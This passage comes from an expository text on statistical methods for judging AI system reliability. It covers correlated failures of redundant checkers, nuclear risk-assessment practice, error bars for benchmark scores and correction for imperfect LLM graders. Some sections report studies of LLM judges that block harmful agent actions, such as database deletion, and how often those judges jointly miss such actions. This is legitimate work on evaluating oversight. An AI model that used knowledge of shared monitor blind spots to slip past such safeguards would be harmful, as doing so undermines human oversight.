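Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, estimate the degree of influence from held-out data, using one criterion for estimating unknowns and another for predicting new observations. The two criteria can lead to different degrees of influence. In one simple example, where the model overstates the noise in the data, the prediction criterion can lead to discarding the prior and plugging in a point estimate. An assessor who wants to estimate the true failure rate should therefore not choose the degree of influence by predictive accuracy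 alone.

The choice is harder with many submodels. With ten submodels, each either cut or left connected, an analyst has 1,024 combinations to choose from. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (Kock, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) gives each submodel its own influence setting between 0 and 1 and uses an optimisation algorithm to search for the best combination. The paper's models have one submodel for each variable and another for how the variables depend on each other. In a simulation with two variables, one of them misspecified, a partial cut worked better than a full cut or no cut. It improved the estimates for the dependence and the misspecified variable but slightly worsened those for the other variable.

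The right amount of feedback also depends on the question. Frazier and Nott applied their rule to data on ancient Mesopotamian farming, where archaeologists wanted to know whether growing cities farmed more land less intensively. The rule gave a full cut for the quantity that measures this, and weights between 0.2 and 1 for five other quantities in the same model. A company that assembles an AI system might need different settings for claims about wrong doses and claims about missing orders.

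### When the trusted estimate is wrong

Cutting feedback requires someone to decide which submodel to trust. Frazier and Nott (2022), in *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference*, assume high confidence in the submodel that supplies the shared quantity. *Modular Bayesian Inference for Partially Misspecified Mixtures with Uncertain Class Labels* (2026) makes a similar assumption for data that come from several classes. Its method protects estimates for the trusted classes however wrong the models of the suspect classes are, but only if the models of the trusted classes are correct.

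Suppose the hospital trusts the supplier's benchmark because it is so large, and blocks feedback from its own 400 recordings, so its 40 observed failures cannot change the estimate of the transcriber's accuracy. The cut posterior then puts that accuracy between 97.7% and 98.3%, when the true figure is about 90%. Carrying the uncertainty forward barely helps, because the posterior reflects only the chance error in 10,000 tests and not the possibility of contamination. Testing the transcriber on 40,000 similarly contaminated recordings would halve the interval's width but leave it centred near 98%.

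A joint analysis that treated the benchmark as uninflated would hardly do better, because it would give its 10,000 recordings nearly all the weight and estimate the accuracy at 97.9%. The hospital's best protection is to compare the two sources before deciding which to trust. Their 8-point gap is more than five times its standard error, far too large to be chance. But if the same faulty marking script had scored both sets of recordings, the two could agree closely, and neither a joint nor a cut analysis would reveal the error.

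## Does the error make a system look safer or more dangerous?

Most of the calculations so far assume, often wrongly, that an assessor who learns more about one component learns nothing about another. The two output checkers in the later version of the hospital assistant might run on the same language model, and the hospital might have only one set of test results for it. If the model misses more errors than those tests indicated, both checkers are worse than the assessor thinks.

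Let *X* and *Y* be the unknown failure rates of two components. The mean of their product is

E[*XY*] = E[*X*]E[*Y*] + Cov(*X*, *Y*)

The last term is the covariance. It is positive if learning that one rate is high would lead the assessor to expect the other to be high. If the assessor's beliefs about the rates are independent, the covariance is zero. Multiplying the means then gives the correct mean and omits only the spread, as it did for the three components that each passed 98 tests in 100. If the covariance isn't zero, the mean is also wrong, and whether it is too high or too low depends on how the components are combined.

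### Two checkers with one unknown miss rate

The checkers form a redundant arrangement, which fails only if all its safeguards fail. Suppose the checkers share one unknown miss rate, and the assessor's probability distribution for that rate has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Suppose also that, whatever the rate is, the checkers miss errors independently of each other.

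The plug-in estimate of the share of errors that get past both checkers is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. But *X* and *Y* are the same quantity here, so their covariance equals its variance, 0.01. The correct mean is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, or 2%. For example, if the miss rate were equally likely to be 0 or 20%, the checkers would jointly miss either nothing or 4% of errors, which averages 2%.

With three checkers, the mean joint miss rate also depends on the shape of the assessor's belief distribution. A Beta(0.8, 7.2) distribution, which has the same mean and standard deviation as before, gives a mean joint miss rate of 0.56%, compared with 0.1% from the plug-in analysis. The second checker cuts the mean rate of missed errors by a factor of 5 and the third by a further factor of 3.6, whereas the plug-in analysis assumes a factor of 10 for each. If two checkers have missed an error, the shared miss rate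 is more likely to be high, so the third is less likely to catch it.

Under the same belief, the true joint miss rate for two checkers has a 63% chance of being below 1%, so the plug-in figure of 1% is more likely to be too high than too low. The mean is still twice the plug-in figure because the joint rate could be much higher, with a 5% chance that it exceeds 9%.

For two components that share a rate, the correct mean is the plug-in figure multiplied by 1 + (standard deviation / mean)². More testing reduces this factor quickly. If the shared model missed 2 errors in 100 tests, then with a uniform prior the correct mean is 32% higher than the square of the mean miss rate. If it missed 20 in 1,000, the correct mean is 5% higher.

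### The same ignorance in a series arrangement

Now suppose the hospital assistant's transcriber, drafting model and order-entry tool share one unknown failure rate, and the assessor's only evidence is a single set of 100 tests with 98 passes. The mean failure rate for the whole assistant is 8.5%, almost the same as the 8.6% for three separately tested components. But the 95th percentile of the failure rate rises from about 13.4% to 17.2%, and the standard deviation rises from 2.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

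The mean barely moves because a series arrangement uses the covariance differently. Two components in series fail with mean probability

E[*X*] + E[*Y*] − E[*X*]E[*Y*] − Cov(*X*, *Y*)

For components in series, the covariance has a minus sign. If two such components shared the checkers' uncertain 10% rate, the plug-in analysis would give a system failure rate of 19%, while the correct mean would be 18%. The correction is one percentage point in both arrangements, but it doubles a joint miss rate of 1% and makes little difference to a failure rate of 19%. Ignoring a shared rate therefore makes a series system look slightly more dangerous on average, while still hiding how high its failure rate could be.

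The spread grows because all three components now share one rate, so they turn out worse or better than expected together. With three separate rates, a component that was better than expected could offset one that was worse.

Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, recommend reporting two figures for the spread of a two-stage pipeline. One is the square root of the summed variances, which assumes independence, and the other is the sum of the standard deviations. For a coding agent that passes work to a web-browsing agent, with standard deviations of 0.031 and 0.065 on a quality score between 0 and 1, the two figures are 0.072 and 0.096. If the errors are positively correlated, the true spread lies between them. Gao and colleagues also warn that the independence figure is too small when the correlation is negative, but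 for a sum of two scores it is too large. A correlation of −0.5 would reduce the spread to 0.056.

Negative covariance is less common but occurs in the earlier pilot example, where the hospital knew how often the whole assistant worked and inferred the drafting model's success rate from that. If the transcriber is better than assumed, the drafting model must have caused more of the pilot's failures, so an assessor who raises the estimate of one success rate must lower the other.

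### How nuclear engineers handle shared ignorance

This problem also arises in nuclear engineering. Engineers usually estimate one pump's failure rate from the records of all similar pumps, so an error in the pooled estimate affects every such pump in a plant's risk analysis. Apostolakis and Kaplan described the effect in 1981, and engineers now call it state-of-knowledge correlation.

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), a report on probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives a worked example. It uses Apostolakis and Kaplan's data on two motor-operated valves in parallel, a system that fails only if both valves fail to open. Each valve's failure probability has a mean of 1.5 × 10⁻³, and the mean of its square is 6.0 × 10⁻⁶.

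| | Valves treated as having separate unknown rates | Valves treated as sharing one unknown rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability that both fail | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 |
| Variance of that probability | 3.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | about 50 |

Both calculations use the full distribution for each valve, but the first is wrong because it treats the two distributions as unrelated. An assessor who replaces every point value with a distribution and then draws each component's value independently will make the same mistake.

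Under the NRC guidance, analysts should group all events whose rates come from the same data. In each run of a Monte Carlo simulation, the software draws one value for the group and uses it for every member. In their cyber-risk model, Murray and colleagues sampled all the factors from one expert at a time, which serves a similar purpose. For the hospital's checkers, the assessor would draw one miss rate per run and square it.

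The correlation matters to the regulator partly because the NRC generally compares the mean risk with its limits, so a plant that should fail can pass if the mean is understated. Ignoring the correlation can also remove a danger from the analysis. A plant has so many possible combinations of failures that analysts discard those below some frequency, such as one in a billion per year. Drouin and colleagues warn that a combination of failures in similar parts may fall below that cut-off only because the analyst ignored the correlation.

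The guidance allows simpler calculations when the correlation is unimportant, but notes that proving that it is unimportant can take as much work as including it.

For a whole plant, the effect is often small. In the Electric Power Research Institute's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), including the correlation raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10% in several sample models. Most of a plant's risk comes from combined failures of unlike parts. But the effect can be large for particular accidents, such as several valves rupturing together.

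EPRI also calculated how much of the total risk can come from pairs of similar parts before the correlation adds 10% to that total. The limit is about 18% if the 95th percentile of the failure rate is three times its median, and about 2% if it is ten times the median. An AI system that relies on two checkers built from one model resembles the pair of valves more than the whole plant, because nearly all of its remaining risk comes from a single combination of failures.

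### When failures coincide on the same inputs

In all of these examples, the components fail independently once their rates are known, but real components may not. A mumbled drug name could make both checkers miss the same error even if the assessor knows that each has a miss rate of exactly 10%. Drouin and colleagues tell analysts to model such common-cause failures as well as state-of-knowledge correlation, because accounting for one does not account for the other.

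The two problems require different tests. If the assessor is unsure of a shared rate, running more tests on the shared model resolves the uncertainty. If the checkers tend to fail on the same inputs, no number of separate tests will reveal it, so the assessor has to run both checkers on the same errors and count how often both miss.

Aerospace researchers studied coincident failures when engineers hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, imagined a large population of programmers who all work from one specification. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the proportion of their programs that would fail on it. If two programs come from the population at random, the probability that both fail on *x* is *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that arise in use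 gives

P(both fail) = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ* across inputs

The earlier identity applies here too, but the variance now measures how much harder some inputs are than others, rather than what the assessor didn't know about the rate. Eckhardt and Lee proved that even independently developed programs fail independently only if every input that arises in practice is equally hard.

Suppose that 90% of the hospital's faulty orders are easy to spot and each checker misses 5% of them, while 10% are hard and each checker misses 55%. Each checker then misses 10% of faulty orders overall, but both miss the same order in 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% of cases, more than three times the 1% given by multiplying their overall miss rates.

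Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to programs developed by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative. Redundancy therefore works best when the safeguards have different weaknesses. If the second checker missed 10% of easy and hard errors alike, the joint miss rate would be 1%. If it caught every hard error and missed 11% of the easy ones, the joint rate would be 0.5%.

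Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, combine the two kinds of dependence. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler. Littlewood and Rushby point out that if each system fails once in 1,000 demands, we cannot conclude that both will fail together only once in a million, because some demands are harder than others for both.

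They get around this by asking instead how likely the simple system is to contain any design fault that could ever cause a critical failure. Whether it contains one doesn't change from one demand to the next, so hard demands cannot link this probability to the primary system's failures. If the assessor knew this probability and the primary system's probability of failure, their product would be a valid upper limit on the chance that both systems fail.

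But the assessor doesn't know the two probabilities, and doubts about them may be linked. Suppose both are 1 in 1,000 if the specification is right, so their product is one in a million. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both teams worked from a specification so wrong that both systems would fail when needed, the overall probability of failure is about 101 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a wrong specification. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can still calculate a cautious upper limit on the probability of failure from just three point estimates. Single values can therefore be enough if the method allows for the dependence between them.

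### How often language models make the same mistakes

Recent experiments suggest that language models often fail on the same inputs. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the hospital's checkers. It tested safeguards that decide whether to block an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. If they had failed independently, 1.1% of these actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did.

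Pairing a judge with a different kind of safeguard worked much better. A set of 174 rules that match patterns in the text missed 13.4% of the actions, and the rules and one judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. The 1.3% is only seven actions, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 2.6%. The rules' developers had also tuned them on part of the test set. On a separate third-party set of cases, where every safeguard missed most of the actions, the rules' errors overlapped more with the judges'. Yang didn't test attackers who adapt to the safeguards.

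When either of two checkers can block an action, a harmful action gets through only if both miss it, but a harmless one is blocked if either raises a false alarm. An assessor who assumes the checkers' errors are independent when they are positively correlated will therefore overestimate both the system's safety and how often it blocks harmless actions.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that converts a correlation into a joint miss rate. If two checkers have known miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

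P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

One study tested 15 models with downloadable weights on true and false claims. In one analysis, simple classifiers read each model's internal activity to predict whether it treated a claim as true. The average correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher across families. Joint error rates ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, largely because some models were much more accurate than others. Choosing a checker from another developer may therefore help less than choosing a more accurate one.

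Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average error correlation was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one. A standard formula for the effective number of votes is

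*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ̄*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ̄* their average correlation. It gives 2.2 for Kohli's panel, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

Kohli used items on which people often disagree and took the majority view of 100 annotators as the correct answer, so some of the shared errors may reflect a debatable answer key. The models are also no longer current. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other tasks. Ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and to only 2.9 on a safety dataset.

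A widely used statistic measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. These figures matter most for a checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the original, since that checker will approve a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake.

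Correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the individual checkers are good. The first two-checker example assumed that each missed 1 error in 100, which gave a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.2, the joint rate would be about 1 in 480, roughly twenty times higher. For checkers that each miss 10% of errors, the same correlation raises the joint rate from 1% to 2.8%. The experiments mostly involved models with error rates of 10% or more, so the correlation may be different for much better checkers.

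### Limits when the dependence is unknown

If an assessor knows each component's failure rate but nothing about how failures coincide, the Fréchet bounds give the full range of possibilities. For two components,

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

The upper limit applies when the better component fails only on inputs where the other also fails. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%. Their joint error rate is 0.5% if they fail independently, but it could be as high as 5%, in which case the weaker checker adds nothing.

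In a series arrangement, the chance that at least one component fails lies between the largest individual failure rate and the sum of all the failure rates, capped at 100%. The following table applies both sets of bounds.

| How failures coincide | Two redundant checkers, each missing 1% | Three components in series, each failing 2% |
|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 0% | 6% |
| Independently | 0.01% | 5.9% |
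| As much as possible | 1% | 2% |

An assessor who wrongly assumes that failures are independent will usually overstate the risk of the series arrangement, because independence is nearly the worst case there. For the checkers, independence is close to the best case, so the true failure rate could be 100 times higher than estimated.

The bounds can also allow for uncertainty about the rates. In the earlier example, three separately tested components each passed 98 of 100 tests. With a uniform prior, there is a 98.3% probability that a given component's failure rate is below about 7.5%. The chance that at least one of the three rates exceeds this limit is at most 5%, however the rates depend on each other. If all three limits hold, the assistant's failure rate cannot exceed their sum, about 22.4%. This is considerably more cautious than the 13.4% for independent rates or the 17.2% for a shared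 rate, but it is on the same scale.

Adding the checkers makes the result far more sensitive to dependence. Suppose the assistant produces a faulty order in 8.6% of consultations and each checker misses 10% of these orders on average. If the checkers' miss rates are known and their misses are independent, about 9 in 10,000 consultations end with an undetected faulty order. If the checkers share the uncertain miss rate from the start of this section, the mean rises to 17 in 10,000. If they jointly miss 5.2% of faulty orders, as Yang's two judges did, it rises to 45. The Fréchet limit is 86.

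Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors that doesn't need an answer key. They give two models pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, so the frequency of such cases is a lower limit on how often both accept a false claim. But the test misses cases where both models accept only the false claim, so models that rarely contradict themselves can pass it and still share many errors.

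A safety claim needs an upper limit on how often both checkers miss the same faulty order, and the hospital can measure this directly by running both on the same set of faulty orders. If they never both miss the same order in 299 independent cases, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 this way would take 29,956 cases, which would eliminate most of the reduction in testing that made separate evaluation attractive.

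## How uncertain are the component scores themselves?

The calculations so far allow only for the chance error in a component's score that comes from a limited number of tests. They assume the tests were independent, the grading was correct, and the test cases resembled real use. But a transcriber's 98 passes in 100 tests might come from recordings of only ten doctors. Another run might have given 96 passes, a different prompt might have given 90, and the grader might have passed some bad transcripts.

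Many published scores lack even an error bar for chance variation. Gao and colleagues list four well-known tests of AI agents that report completion rates without confidence intervals. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments from early 2026, says that consistent practices for valid AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

### Error bars for a test score

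Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model gets a share *s* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For 98 passes in 100 tests, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points and the interval runs from 95.3% to 100.7%, although no pass rate can exceed 100%.

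The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that a few hundred questions are often too few for this approximation. They simulated test sets for models whose true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

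The shortfall is worse for very reliable components. If the true pass rate is 98%, the component will pass every question on about 13% of 100-question test sets. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the component were certain to be perfect. Mainly for this reason, its 95% intervals contain a true rate of 98% only about 87% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, whose limits are

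(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 98 passes in 100 tests, this gives 93.0% to 99.4%, and the Beta posterior with a uniform prior gives the same limits to one decimal place. The component's failure rate could therefore plausibly be as high as 7.0%, compared with 4.7% under the normal approximation.

Small test sets are still common because good tasks are expensive to write. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a current test of AI agents, has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page. If an agent completes half of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 38% to 62%.

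### Questions that come in groups

Test questions often share a source, such as a passage of text or a speaker. If a transcriber struggles with one doctor's accent, it will probably fail on several of that doctor's recordings, so ten recordings of one doctor provide less information about its accuracy than one recording from each of ten doctors. Miller compared the usual standard error with one that allows for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the usual one. The ratio was 1.88 on a set of maths problems translated into several languages, but only 1.10 on another reading test.

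Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 maths problems from a larger collection. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The usual 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

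The earlier formula for the effective number of judges also applies to questions that share a source. Qiu estimated a correlation of 0.74 between results on problems from the same maths template, so 100 problems from ten templates give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, 100 recordings of ten doctors would give only as much information as about 53 independent recordings.

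When there are few sources, the test results alone are not enough to estimate how much sources differ. Qiu tried to correct the intervals by resampling whole sources, but coverage recovered only to 85% with ten maths templates and was zero when 40 coding tasks all came from one software project. Using a correlation estimated from other data worked better, with coverage of 93% to 98% for a model's average success rate on a single attempt. A supplier that has tested its transcriber on hundreds of doctors could help the hospital by reporting this correlation along with the score.

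### Running the same test again

An AI agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on 500 coding tasks, using two sets of tools and two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words. They repeated each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Results varied even at temperature zero, which should in theory make them repeatable. This was partly because of rounding and the way servers batch requests.

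This variation does not need to be added to Miller's standard error, which already includes it. The variance of a score has two parts:

(variance in difficulty between questions + average variance between attempts at the same question) / *n*

The law of total variance also applies to a component's own score, which varies with both the choice of tasks and randomness between attempts. Devstral-2, one model in the experiment, averaged 34.9% with one set of tools. A single run on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so about half of the variance came from randomness between attempts. Averaging many runs could reduce the standard error to about 1.5 points, but reducing it further would take new tasks.

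*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST's guidance on evaluation statistics, builds on this kind of decomposition. It recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell-shaped distribution.

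NIST tried the approach on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy, the usual standard error was valid, but running each question several times narrowed the intervals. Statistical mixed models narrowed them further but required extra assumptions. For benchmark accuracy, the usual intervals were too wide because they include uncertainty from sampling questions, even though the benchmark's questions are fixed. Two AI models can therefore differ clearly on a particular benchmark even when there is little evidence that they differ on similar questions in general.

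An average score can also hide how results vary. One group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, their results varied less when a question was repeated but more from one question to another. If a component's failures follow that pattern, a tester will learn little from rerunning the same test cases and should write new ones.

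### The prompt, the tools and the effort to get a good score

The choice of tools can affect a score far more than chance does. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with a simple set of tools and 34.9% with a more elaborate one. Another model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. These models are old, but the results show that an error bar from a single setup can be very misleading. Ten runs with the elaborate tools would give Devstral-2 a narrow interval around 35%, even though the same model can score above 60% with the simple ones.

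The test environment can also affect the score. Terminal-Bench 4.0 reset the limits on time, processing power and memory, so fewer agents ran out of time and the measurements became less noisy.

Capability elicitation means adjusting the prompt, settings and tools to find out what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies, warns that poor elicitation can significantly underestimate a model, but doesn't say by how much. An underestimate is dangerous if the claim is that a model is too weak to help an attacker, as it might be in the cyber-risk model. The hospital needs to know how well its transcriber works with the settings it will use, so a better score under other settings is relevant only if the hospital adopts them.

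Elicitation can also make a score too high if testers adjust the prompt on the same questions they use for the final result. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. This split removes the upward bias but makes the final score less precise, because it is based on fewer questions. A 100-question test would leave only 20 to 30 for the final score, and even 25 passes out of 25 gives a Wilson interval that goes down to 87%.

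### A grader that makes mistakes

Suppose the hospital wants to know how often its drafting model writes a faulty order. Doctors don't have time to check every order, so a second language model grades 1,000 of them and flags 8% as faulty. Some of the flagged orders will be fine, and the grader will have missed some faulty ones.

The hospital checks the grader on orders that doctors have already labelled. It flags 90 of 100 faulty orders, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.90. It correctly passes 95 of 100 sound orders, so its estimated specificity is 0.95. Let *θ* be the true share of faulty orders, *p* the share that the grader flags, *q*₁ its sensitivity and *q*₀ its specificity. Flags come from faulty orders that the grader catches and sound orders that it wrongly flags:

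*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

Solving for *θ* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85 = 3.5%

The raw figure of 8% was more than twice as high, mostly because of false alarms.

The delta method estimates the standard error of the corrected rate by multiplying each input's standard error by the slope of the result with respect to that input. Differentiating the formula gives slopes of 1/*J* for *p*, (1 − *θ*)/*J* for *q*₀ and −*θ*/*J* for *q*₁, where *J* is the denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1.

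| Input | Estimate | Standard error (points) | Slope | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 8% | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Specificity | 95% | 2.18 | 1.13 | 2.47 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 3.00 | −0.04 | 0.12 |

The three inputs come from separate samples, so the squares of the contributions add up to the variance:

Var(*θ*) ≈ [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / *J*²

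Here *n* is the number of graded orders (1,000), and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of labelled orders that are sound (100) and faulty (100). The standard error is about 2.7 points. An analyst who treats the grader's error rates as known will keep only the first term and report a standard error of about 1.0 point.

That plug-in analysis gives a 95% interval of 1.6% to 5.5% for the drafting model's error rate, which suggests that the model makes some errors but not many. The full calculation gives −1.7% to 8.8%, or zero to 8.8% because a rate can't be negative. A grader with a true specificity of 92% could easily pass 95 of 100 sound orders, and its false alarms alone would explain all 80 flags.

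Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same variance formula but recommend a modified interval for small samples. This adjustment adds a few imaginary results to each sample, much as a uniform prior does, and shifts the interval's centre slightly. For the hospital's data, the modified interval runs from zero to 8.1%, so the conclusion barely changes.

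Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with 1,000 answers and 200 labelled examples. The simulated grader correctly labelled 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Intervals based on its raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of the true accuracy where the two kinds of mistake cancelled out. Their interval, which corrects for these mistakes, contained it about 95% of the time.

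Grading 100,000 orders instead of 1,000 would reduce the hospital's standard error only from 2.7 to 2.5 points. Labelling 1,000 sound orders instead of 100 would reduce it to 1.3. If the hospital can label only 200 orders, it would label about eight sound orders for every faulty one under Lee and colleagues' approximate rule, giving a standard error of about 2.1 points.

Even so, the grader may not be worth using for this purpose. If doctors checked 200 randomly chosen orders and ignored the grader, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, half that of the original calculation. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on one benchmark, and none was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone. A grader is more likely to help when it is very accurate and the true rate is near one half, where estimates from human labels are least precise.

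The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for the labelled examples as for the answers it grades. Lee and colleagues consider this plausible when the grader and its prompt stay the same, and show that their correction then works even if the share of correct answers differs between the two sets. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that a grader's error rates can depend heavily on which model wrote the answers.

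Fiedler had two graders assess two models' answers to maths and biology questions, and measured the graders' quality with *J*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. *J* ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. One grader scored 0.38 on one model's biology answers but only 0.09 on the other's. Because the correction divides by *J*, a low value greatly magnifies any error. The hospital's grader has a *J* of 0.85, so chance error in the share flagged is multiplied by about 1.2, but a *J* of 0.09 would multiply it by 11.

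In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same estimated error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. In simulations, when *J* differed enough between the models, the corrected comparison was less accurate than one based on the raw scores. The hospital should therefore have doctors label new examples when it replaces the drafting model, even if it keeps the same grader.

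### Discounting a traffic-sign score

Herd and Burton (2024) tried to include other sources of uncertainty in the error bar in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*. They trained an image classifier on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 kinds of sign, and measured how often it recognised the signs that mark construction sites. A self-driving car that misses one might fail to hand control back to the driver. The classifier recognised 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test set, or 98%.

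Herd and Burton used subjective logic, which divides an assessor's opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. They added two imaginary results to represent the prior, which gave a belief of 470/482, a disbelief of 10/482 and an uncertainty of 2/482. These values correspond to a Beta distribution, for which they report a 95% interval from 95.6% to 99.1%. Those limits match a 99% interval, and the 95% interval runs from about 96.2% to 98.9%.

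Herd and Burton then discounted this opinion for doubts about the classifier's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. The rule multiplies belief and disbelief by the assessor's trust in the calibration, here 0.995, and moves the remainder to uncertainty. The lower limit fell to 94%, and they conclude that a safety assessor should assume no more than that. The small discount had a large effect because the initial uncertainty was so low that the discount more than doubled it, as if the test had used fewer than half as many images. The paper prints a calibration uncertainty of 0.0002, but its formula gives 0.004, which would lower the limit further, to about 93%.

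Another discount depended on how many combinations of conditions, such as rain, fog and darkness, the test images included. If the images covered 99% of the combinations, the lower limit was 91%. If they covered 90%, it was 70%, about what a test with fewer than 20 images would give.

Herd and Burton conclude that single metrics tend to overestimate performance, but this result depends on their discounting rule. The rule can only move weight towards uncertainty, so any imperfect secondary score will lower the limit. They did not test the classifier on new images to see whether it recognised fewer than 98% of construction signs, and they say the method needs empirical checks. The calibration discount is especially hard to justify, because the 470 correct answers already reflect any mistakes the classifier made on the test images. Doubts about missing weather conditions are more reasonable,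 because the test results can't show how the classifier performs in conditions the images didn't include. But the experiment doesn't show that missing 10% of combinations should count as much as losing more than 90% of the images.

### Doubts that more tests cannot remove

More tests reduce sampling error, but not the difference between what a benchmark measures and what the assessor wants to know. The International Network's guidance distinguishes construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, from external validity, which is whether results under test conditions carry over to real conditions. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to demonstrate external validity.

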